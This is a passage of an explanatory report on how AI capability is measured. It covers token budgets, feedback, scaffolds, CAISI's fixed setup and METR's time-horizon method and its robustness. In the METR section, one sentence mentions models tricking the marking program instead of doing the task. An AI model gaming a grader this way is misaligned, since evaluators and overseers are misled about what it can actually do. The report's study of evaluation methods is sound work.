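| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
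| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Two of six with feedback, one without |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| Capture-the-flag tasks (71 small hacking problems) | 2.5–50 million | 50 million | Not reported | All ten |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network) | 10–100 million | 100 million | Not reported | Three of five |

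McFadyen and colleagues describe their budgets as 10 to 1,000 times the benchmarks' usual ones, but the increase varied widely. On HealthBench, they used 625 times the usual budget and scores barely improved. On SWE-Bench Pro, they used less than twice the most generous published limit, so the small gain there is little evidence of what a large increase would do.

The size of a gain also depends on the starting token budget. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench is measured from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the usual range. AISI's July summary, *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Many published results used budgets between those two starting points, but the exact budget is often unknown. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 model announcements, leaderboards and papers that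 reported scores on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget. More than half didn't state how many attempts the models had at each task.

The gains in mathematics and on the expert questions had a spread between models almost as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also contributed only 12 problems, so each is worth more than 8 percentage points. The cybersecurity evidence is broader. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its capture-the-flag tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more, and that none completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

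### Which models lose most from a small budget

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often lose more points than older ones under a tight budget, so a fixed limit can flatten the trend as well as lower it. They measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks, then calculated the rank correlation between that gain and the model's release date. The correlation is 1 if every newer model gains more than every older one, and 0 if there is no pattern.

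The rank correlation between how new a model is and how much it gained from a larger budget was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks. It was 0.60 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, which with six models means that the newer model gained more in 12 of the 15 pairs. It was 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on the other two benchmarks. The claim that fixed budgets understate newer models more is therefore well supported for capture-the-flag tasks and plausible for command-line work and mathematics, but there is no sign of the effect in medical conversations.

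Newer models mostly did better because they could solve more tasks, and solve them more consistently. The number of tasks they solved at least twice was higher on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, and they were more consistent on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six. They also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets than their predecessors, so crossing curves like those of A and B were probably not typical between generations. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

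The inference budget can have a large effect on a trend. AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

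### Being told the answer is right

In the tests with feedback, the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. Without feedback, the model saw the same neutral message every time. Letting models resubmit raised success on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points with feedback and by 9 points without it. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where success rose by 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the remaining three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success.

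Feedback tells a model when its answer is right, and knowing that is part of the ability the test is meant to measure. Some real tasks provide the same feedback. A programmer can run the tests, and a hacker can see whether the break-in worked, but a patient who asks about symptoms has no such check. A score with feedback therefore describes what a model can do where answers are easy to check, and it can't replace a score without feedback on other tasks. The two cybersecurity benchmarks were run only with feedback, which suits their subject.

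Even the scores without feedback are generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct, including when it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

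With this scoring, the curve also can never fall, so it can't show when extra computation lowers performance. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of runs. A curve based on the model's final answer would be useful alongside AISI's, at least for tasks where users can't check the result.

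Flat curves also need careful interpretation. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating itself, and only 2% used up the 5 million tokens. The curve flattened largely because models ran out of different things to try, and they might have done better with another scaffold.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can let a model spend 10 million tokens on one attempt, in which it builds on earlier work and corrects its mistakes, or on ten separate attempts of 1 million tokens each. Under the usual rule for separate attempts, the model passes if any of them succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The pass rate is higher even though the model is no better at the task, and someone still has to find the right answer among the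 ten.

McFadyen and colleagues compared both uses of the same total budget:

| Benchmark | One attempt, whole budget | Ten attempts, a tenth each | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
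| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

The performance curves for one long attempt and for ten shorter attempts sharing the same total budget cross at a point that depends on the task. On a long software task, a tenth of a small budget is too little to make progress, and splitting the budget starts to help only near the largest budget tested. Short questions need little work per attempt, so splitting helps at all but the smallest budgets.

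The result for Humanity's Last Exam is solid, because the model that graded the answers accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong ones in a check against two stronger graders. The 28-point gain on HealthBench is less reliable and is probably partly luck. The grader's scores there had errors in both directions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but they don't when the evaluator keeps the best of ten scores, because scores that are too high by mistake are more likely to be picked.

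The benefit of splitting the budget into many short attempts has shrunk with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who chose many short attempts when they were the best use of extra compute, and kept the method for consistency, would now understate progress. A comparison across model generations should therefore state both the total budget and how the evaluator divided it.

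### Separating the scaffold from the model

All of AISI's curves come from one scaffold, and a different one could raise or lower them. Meng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kapoor and co-authors as showing that the choice of scaffold can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Opus 4.5's two CORE-Bench scores are consistent with that claim, although Vats and Golev found much smaller gaps between coding scaffolds.

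For a long time, there was little data for separating the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found that, in earlier tests of their nine models, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same scaffold. They then did 21,730 runs of their own, varying the model, the benchmark and, for several benchmarks, the scaffold.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the two effects with a formula adapted from exam statistics:

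probability of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. If a model has an ability of 1, its scaffold adds 0.5, and the task has a difficulty of 1.5, then ability plus scaffold minus difficulty is 0 and the agent succeeds half the time. With a weaker scaffold, worth −0.5, the total is −1 and the success rate drops to 27%.

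To estimate these quantities, an analyst needs models that have run in more than one scaffold. If evaluators have run models A and B in scaffold X, and B also in scaffold Y, the analyst can compare the scaffolds using B's results and the models using the results in X, then use both comparisons to predict how A would do in Y. The same method can link leaderboards, because the same models and scaffolds appear on several of them even when the same pairs don't. Ge and colleagues used it on four coding benchmarks. On the two that had more than one scaffold, their predictions for unseen pairs were significantly better than assuming each task's average success rate.

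The method can't handle a model or scaffold that is missing from the data, or an agent that combines several models. A more serious problem for tracking progress is that it treats a scaffold as equally helpful to every model. Under that assumption, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code would have to help both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 or hurt both, but on CORE-Bench it hurt Opus 4.1 and helped Opus 4.5. Two models on one benchmark don't refute a formula that predicts well on average, but this kind of error would distort a trend if the benefit of a scaffold changes from one generation of models to the next.

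Separating the effect of the model from that of the scaffold requires running old models in new scaffolds and new models in old ones. More data of the usual kind won't help, because new models mostly run in new scaffolds. These runs are tedious, and they get harder once a developer withdraws the old model.

### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

Evaluators who don't want to estimate the scaffold's effect can use the same scaffold for every model, or compare models using the best scaffold they find for each. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scores higher or lower than Opus 4.1 depending on which scaffold both models use. With the better scaffold for each model, Opus 4.1 scores 51% and Opus 4.5 scores 78%.

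Testing models in the same scaffold shows how performance changes when only the model changes. That is the natural comparison for a claim about models, but the result holds only for that scaffold, and an old scaffold may suit old models better. Keeping a scaffold fixed also takes work. Kapoor and colleagues found that an update to OpenAI's interface had broken several scaffolds for two OpenAI models, and that scaffolds can fail silently, which makes a model look weaker than it is. They also discarded the results from one scaffold in their own tests because it had leaked data that made them invalid.

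Testing each model with its best scaffold shows what people could get out of it with the tools available at the time. This is closer to what a safety decision needs, since an attacker has no reason to choose a poor scaffold. However, "best" means the best found so far, and a developer will usually have searched longer than an outside evaluator. Trends measured this way also count advances in ordinary software as progress in the models.

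For a long-run indicator, it is safer to publish a series of results from one fixed scaffold and report the best known result beside it. ARC Prize did this in effect when it ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. When the fixed scaffold becomes obsolete, the evaluator can connect the old series to the new one by running a few old and new models in both the old scaffold and its replacement.

### How CAISI fixes the setup

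The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the fixed approach. It runs most of its agent benchmarks with one standard agent, which has the same reason-and-act loop as in the AISI study. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, lists budgets of 500,000 weighted tokens per task for SWE-Bench Verified, a software-repair test, and 1 million for two other benchmarks.

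The weighting deals with a quirk of agents. Each time an agent acts, the software usually sends the model the whole conversation again, so a plain count includes the same text many times over. CAISI instead calculates:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 tokens of distinct text, and that resending brings the total input to 15 million. The weighted count is 200,000 + 115,000 + 300,000, or 615,000. A plain count of all input and output would be 15.2 million, about 25 times as many. CAISI's limit of 1 million is therefore much less strict than it looks beside AISI's budgets, and comparing the two requires converting the units first. The weights roughly follow companies' prices, which are lower for new input than for output and very low for repeated input.

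To avoid measuring the wrong thing, CAISI also runs downloadable models on its own servers, and it checked its GLM-5.2 setup by reproducing two of the developer's published results. It tested the capabilities of American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, because a blocked request would otherwise count as a failure. The design still has exceptions. One hacking benchmark has a limit of 300 messages instead of a token budget, and its scaffold was adjusted to resemble the benchmark's official one. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to format its answer. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

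Fixing the setup makes CAISI's results comparable with each other, though less so with other evaluators' results. In its May 2026 evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI notes that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and budget. The same evaluation put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones, while the developer's own figures implied about two months. This difference is not good evidence of a scaffold effect, because the two estimates rely largely on different benchmarks, including private ones in CAISI's case.

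The main weakness is that CAISI reports performance at only one budget per benchmark. If one model levels off early and another keeps improving, as in the example of A and B, CAISI's ranking may hold only near the chosen limit. Adding a curve like AISI's would show whether the ranking changes at other budgets, but it would require longer runs.

### The cost, and what evaluators can't reach

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each, and the runs averaged about 115,000 tokens. Evaluations with large budgets can use far more tokens. If every attempt in AISI's main experiment had used its full allowance, each model would have used about 55 billion tokens, and the capture-the-flag tasks would have added nearly 18 billion. Most attempts stopped well short of their allowance, but running the main experiment in three scaffolds instead of one would still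 have tripled the number of attempts, from 23,880 to 71,640.

Evaluators are looking for ways to spend less. Ge and colleagues cite a typical cost of $350 to $500 for running one agent through SWE-Bench Verified, and suggest testing new pairs of model and scaffold on a small set of well-chosen tasks. AISI is trying to predict performance at large budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the minimum budget for each test at which a model has stopped solving more tasks. Neither method is dependable yet, and prediction from cheaper runs is hardest when the relationship between budget and performance is different for newer models.

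Harder tasks will require larger inference budgets. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a solution rose with the time a skilled person would take. According to its fitted curves, a task 40 times as long needs roughly 13 to 40 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Projections to very long tasks are therefore uncertain, but by either estimate, a budget that is ample for a day's work will cut off many week-long projects before the model has had a fair chance to finish.

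Companies can already use larger budgets and more elaborate agent setups than the AISI study did. On MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens, ten times the largest budget in the study, and made progress that earlier models could not. A developer can also run many agents together, have one model check another's work, and use scaffolds that it hasn't released. McFadyen and colleagues tried none of these methods, and their newest model dates from April 2026. Their results are therefore a lower bound on what a leading laboratory could get from the same models, and nobody outside the laboratories can say how much higher the real figure is.

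The floor also goes out of date without any change to the model. As tokens become cheaper, users can afford budgets that only a large company could pay for at the time of the evaluation. A model that looked safe at 50 million tokens may need another test at 500 million a year later.

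## The length of task an AI can complete

Training operations and tokens are both units of computing, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each one. In March 2025, METR proposed using a human expert's working time as the unit instead. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs to do it, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's chart of these horizons against release dates soon became famous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the *New York Times* has compared the chart to Moore's law, but that each point on it is a statistical estimate that could be made differently.

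### From a stopwatch to a horizon

To measure the length of tasks, METR first times people doing them. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. If nobody attempts a task or succeeds at it, METR estimates its length.

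METR then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it on each task six to eight times, with limits on tokens and time. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the marking program instead of doing the task, and they check that the token budget was large enough. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

METR fits a curve to the passes and fails:

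P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human. The analyst picks the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR also groups similar tasks into families and gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that twenty variants of one problem don't count as twenty independent tests.

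Take a model with *h* = 4.9 hours and *β* = 0.54, which is close to METR's estimates of the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. To find its 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

log₂ t = log₂ h − (ln 4) / β = log₂ h − 2.57

The 80% horizon is therefore 2.57 halvings below 4.9 hours. Since 2^2.57 is about 5.9, that comes to 294 minutes ÷ 5.9, or just under 50 minutes. The same curve gives a prediction for every other length:

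| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 50 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 78% |
| 4.9 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 28% |

With *β* = 1 and the same *h*, the 80% horizon would be almost two hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on short tasks.

The 80% figure is less informative than it looks because it is calculated from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that a model can improve on very hard tasks and get a lower 80% horizon as a result. The extra successes on long tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it predicts more failures on short tasks even if the model's results on those tasks haven't changed.

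An AI with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data: 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

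AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. This may be because they run a steady risk of a fatal mistake for as long as they work, or because more of the longer tasks are beyond their ability. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, argues that horizon curves can't separate these explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can. The explanation affects whether retrying would let an agent complete longer tasks, since retrying helps only if the agent is capable of the task and failed by chance.

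### What the hours refer to

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a human expert would need for the task, used as a measure of its difficulty. People often misread them as how long the AI can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent could therefore have a 12-hour horizon while finishing each task in two hours. Running for a week without solving anything would not give it a longer one.

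Adding more small jobs doesn't make a task longer either. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR's expert contractors are also seeing the task for the first time, as a freelancer or new hire would. Someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner, so a 12-hour horizon compares an AI with a day and a half of an outsider's work rather than an experienced employee's.

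The time people take to complete a task doesn't depend on how an AI works. METR can therefore use it to place GPT-2, which in 2019 could do little more than continue a text, on the same scale as an agent that runs programs and corrects its own mistakes. GPT-2 has a horizon of about two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, an increase of more than 14 doublings.

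The time a task takes a human doesn't depend on how an AI is built, but an AI's score on that scale still depends on how evaluators run it. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model after a trial on a small set of tasks, and the oldest models need a substantially different scaffold to take the tests at all. The token budget also affects the score, as it did for the time horizons in AISI's hacking tests.

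### How the models outgrew the tasks

METR's first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. The shortest, which take people a few seconds, were written for the suite. Longer ones came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench, a small set of research-engineering problems. When METR published the method, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of a little under an hour.

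By the end of 2025, the suite was too easy to measure much about a model that solved nearly all its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks took contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Tasks of eight hours or more increased from 14 to 31. METR had timed people successfully completing only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

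METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models in the old version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed heavy changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were among those left out, so the long trend back to 2019 combines old figures with new ones.

Version 1.1 was adequate only briefly. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, she had joined METR and Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast was too low, but she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

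An interval this wide is expected when a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires some tasks that it mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. Version 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours and few that come close. If a model solves most of the suite, the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve and a handful of results. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon at that point.

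METR followed with a set of longer tasks, known as TH2, on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results along with METR's own capability index. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. On tasks with checkable answers, the length of task models could complete was still growing exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months.

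At that pace a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. The two figures cover different years and come from different tasks, so they don't show that progress has tripled in speed. METR's switch from version 1.0 to 1.1 shows how much changing the tasks alone can affect the measured growth.

### The same models on two suites

For seven models, METR lists the 50% horizon under both versions, in minutes. The figures are from January 2026, before a correction that METR made in March:

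| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nearly all the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one.

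One way to check this is to plot the logarithm of the new horizons against the logarithm of the old. If the new suite had just made every horizon 10% longer, the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1, and growth rates would be unaffected. The slope is 1.206 in one fit, and 1.26 for the seven models in the table. With a slope of 1.26, models that were ten times apart on the old suite are about 18 times apart on the new one, and doubling times shrink by a factor of 1.26. METR's own figures fit this well, with a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one.

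Almost all the extra steepness comes from the two versions of GPT-4. Without them, the slope for the remaining five models is about 1.03, or almost no change. Five models is a very small sample, and GPT-5 still rose much more than Opus 4.5. Even so, the two suites seem to give fairly similar distances between recent models but different distances between those models and GPT-4. That difference is a problem because the first reasoning models arrived in that gap.

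METR attributes the shift to the new tasks, which probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It switched to new evaluation software at the same time, but measured the effect of that change separately and found it relatively small. The doubling time for the trend since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. That shift is nearly as large as the one in the trend since 2023, and as large as some of the accelerations that people discuss.

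### How much the analysis matters

In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its calculation. Its fitting software had applied regularization, a penalty on steep curves that METR had not intended to include. This made the curves too shallow, and for strong models a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR's Alexander Barry then looked for other choices that might matter as much. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, followed in November with ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, which concentrated on the human times. Together their tests show how far the hours can move without any change in the AI's results:

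| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for random error in human times | About 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
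| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28–47% higher |
| A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people | Up to 2.3 times higher or lower |

The curve METR fits can lower a model's 50% horizon when the model's results improve. The formula predicts near-certain success on the easiest tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and each failure has a large effect on the fit. When Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The curve could drop more steeply because it no longer had to fit failures on trivial tasks. Barry also found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen task families best, which suggests that the individual slopes are partly noise.

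A few tasks can also change a model's time horizon by hours. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem in general, so the difference could arise without any cheating.

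Developers could cheat on this measure, or at least choose training data with the chart in mind. *How to game the METR plot*, from December 2025, suggests that a developer who wanted a longer horizon could train on hacking contests. It points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a zero success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Only six tasks were in that range, most of them hacking contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training for those because they are dangerous. The larger version 1.1 of the task set makes this strategy harder but not impossible.

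The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. Of the 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in version 1.1, 96 have lengths based on timing people, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Barry estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of the true length, and a researcher's guess within a factor of four. Random error of this size makes the results less precise and can also bias them. The longest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks, and the best models' horizons are probably too high.

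Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the times of people who finished, so it excludes anyone who would have needed much longer and gave up, which makes the task look shorter than it is. I'd hesitate to add these two corrections together, since they come from different analyses, but they are similar in size and opposite in direction, which is a reason not to accept a large revision based on either one alone.

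Doubling times are much more stable. They moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that changes all task times by the same factor cancels out. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the trend line keeps its slope. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the slope. For example, if METR's strongest contractors took on the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look too short, later models would get horizons that are too low, and METR would be understating the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

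This robustness is also limited to errors in the human times for a given set of tasks. METR's change of task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Readers naturally treat the two rises as equal steps, which is right if difficulty for an AI increases by the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes a human. METR's formula assumes that it does.

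Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve that can only rise, shared by all the models:

log-odds of success = ability of the AI − β × f(log₂ t)

The function *f* converts the time a task takes a human into difficulty for an AI. A fuller version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty and related tasks can be similarly difficult. Nguyen and Fithian checked the predictions on task families they had left out of the fit.

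The curve relating difficulty to task length was close to straight for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both versions of the new model predicted results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures. However, most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the differences for individual AI models were mostly too small to be sure of.

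Those are the models of the GPT-4 era. For some of them, the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but for the strongest models the curves are nearly the same. Both versions of GPT-4 in the table above are in the flat stretch, which is another reason to distrust any precise ratio between GPT-4's horizon and a recent agent's.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these abilities to match METR's axis, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons, and much closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good plot of general ability on these tasks, with slightly wrong labels on its time axis. It can be used with few worries to judge whether AI progress has been steady, but using it to work out what GPT-4 could do in terms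 of human minutes needs more care.

How difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours is unknown. It might flatten again, perhaps because a week's work consists of many steps that a good agent can already do. Horizons would then rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability. If difficulty instead rises steeply because long projects need skills that short ones don't, horizons would stall while models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian warn that METR's standard formula would not detect either change. TH2 extends the chart into this range, so if the new trend bends suddenly, researchers would need to check whether the relationship between task length and difficulty has changed before attributing the bend to a change in AI progress.

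### Exponential or S-shaped

METR doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons, so the exponential trend is a finding rather than an assumption. Other curves can fit the same data. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a sigmoid (a curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off) and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point.

METR had considered sigmoid (S-shaped) curves and rejected them as forecasts. The first half of a sigmoid looks much like an exponential, so if the data come only from that half, tiny differences between points lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, concluded more broadly that the data are compatible with several shapes of growth.

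Later models showed that growth had continued at least as fast as before, instead of slowing as predicted. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the best horizon from around 5 hours to around 12, a larger gain in hours than all previous models had made together. Its confidence interval reached down almost to Opus 4.5's level, so that result alone could have been luck. Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what the task suite could measure, and the November tasks gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. The data can't rule out an S-curve with a later turning point, for the same reason they couldn't establish the first one.

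Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. He said they describe a task of typical difficulty, but tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it, so the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task would be much shorter.

I doubt that the error is as large as tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length, and its curves for the strongest models are almost the same as METR's. Barry's alternative curves mostly raised recent 80% horizons, by up to 100%. But competent people can get a number ten times lower or two times higher from the same results, which makes it a poor basis for a threshold. By Moss's own estimate, the change would move forecasts by at most about a year, because it shifts the trend's level but not its slope.

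### Other kinds of work

All of these results come from software tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR has tried the method in other fields and found similar exponential trends, but with time horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. No single number can therefore describe AI's time horizon in general, and anyone who quotes one should name the kind of task.

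In some fields the method hardly works, because the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt with video understanding and a 2026 study of a broad range of labour-market tasks. In both, the relation was weak. A curve fitted to such data still crosses 50% somewhere, but the crossing point means very little, because an AI might fail a five-minute task and pass a five-hour one.

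Operating a computer through its screen seems to be one of the fields where length does matter and the level is much lower. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks of this kind, with human times that two annotators estimated. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, had these success rates:

| Estimated human time | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 24.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 19.0% |
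| 90–137 minutes | 16.7% |
| 137–163 minutes | 4.8% |
| 163–360 minutes | 0% |

The success rate never comes near 50%, so the tested range includes no task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Scoring was strict, counting a task only if the agent met every checkpoint, and the 500-step limit may have cut some attempts short. Each group also has only 17 to 25 tasks. Even so, a model released the same spring that METR ran out of software tasks could not reliably finish a half-hour job in a set of ordinary programs.

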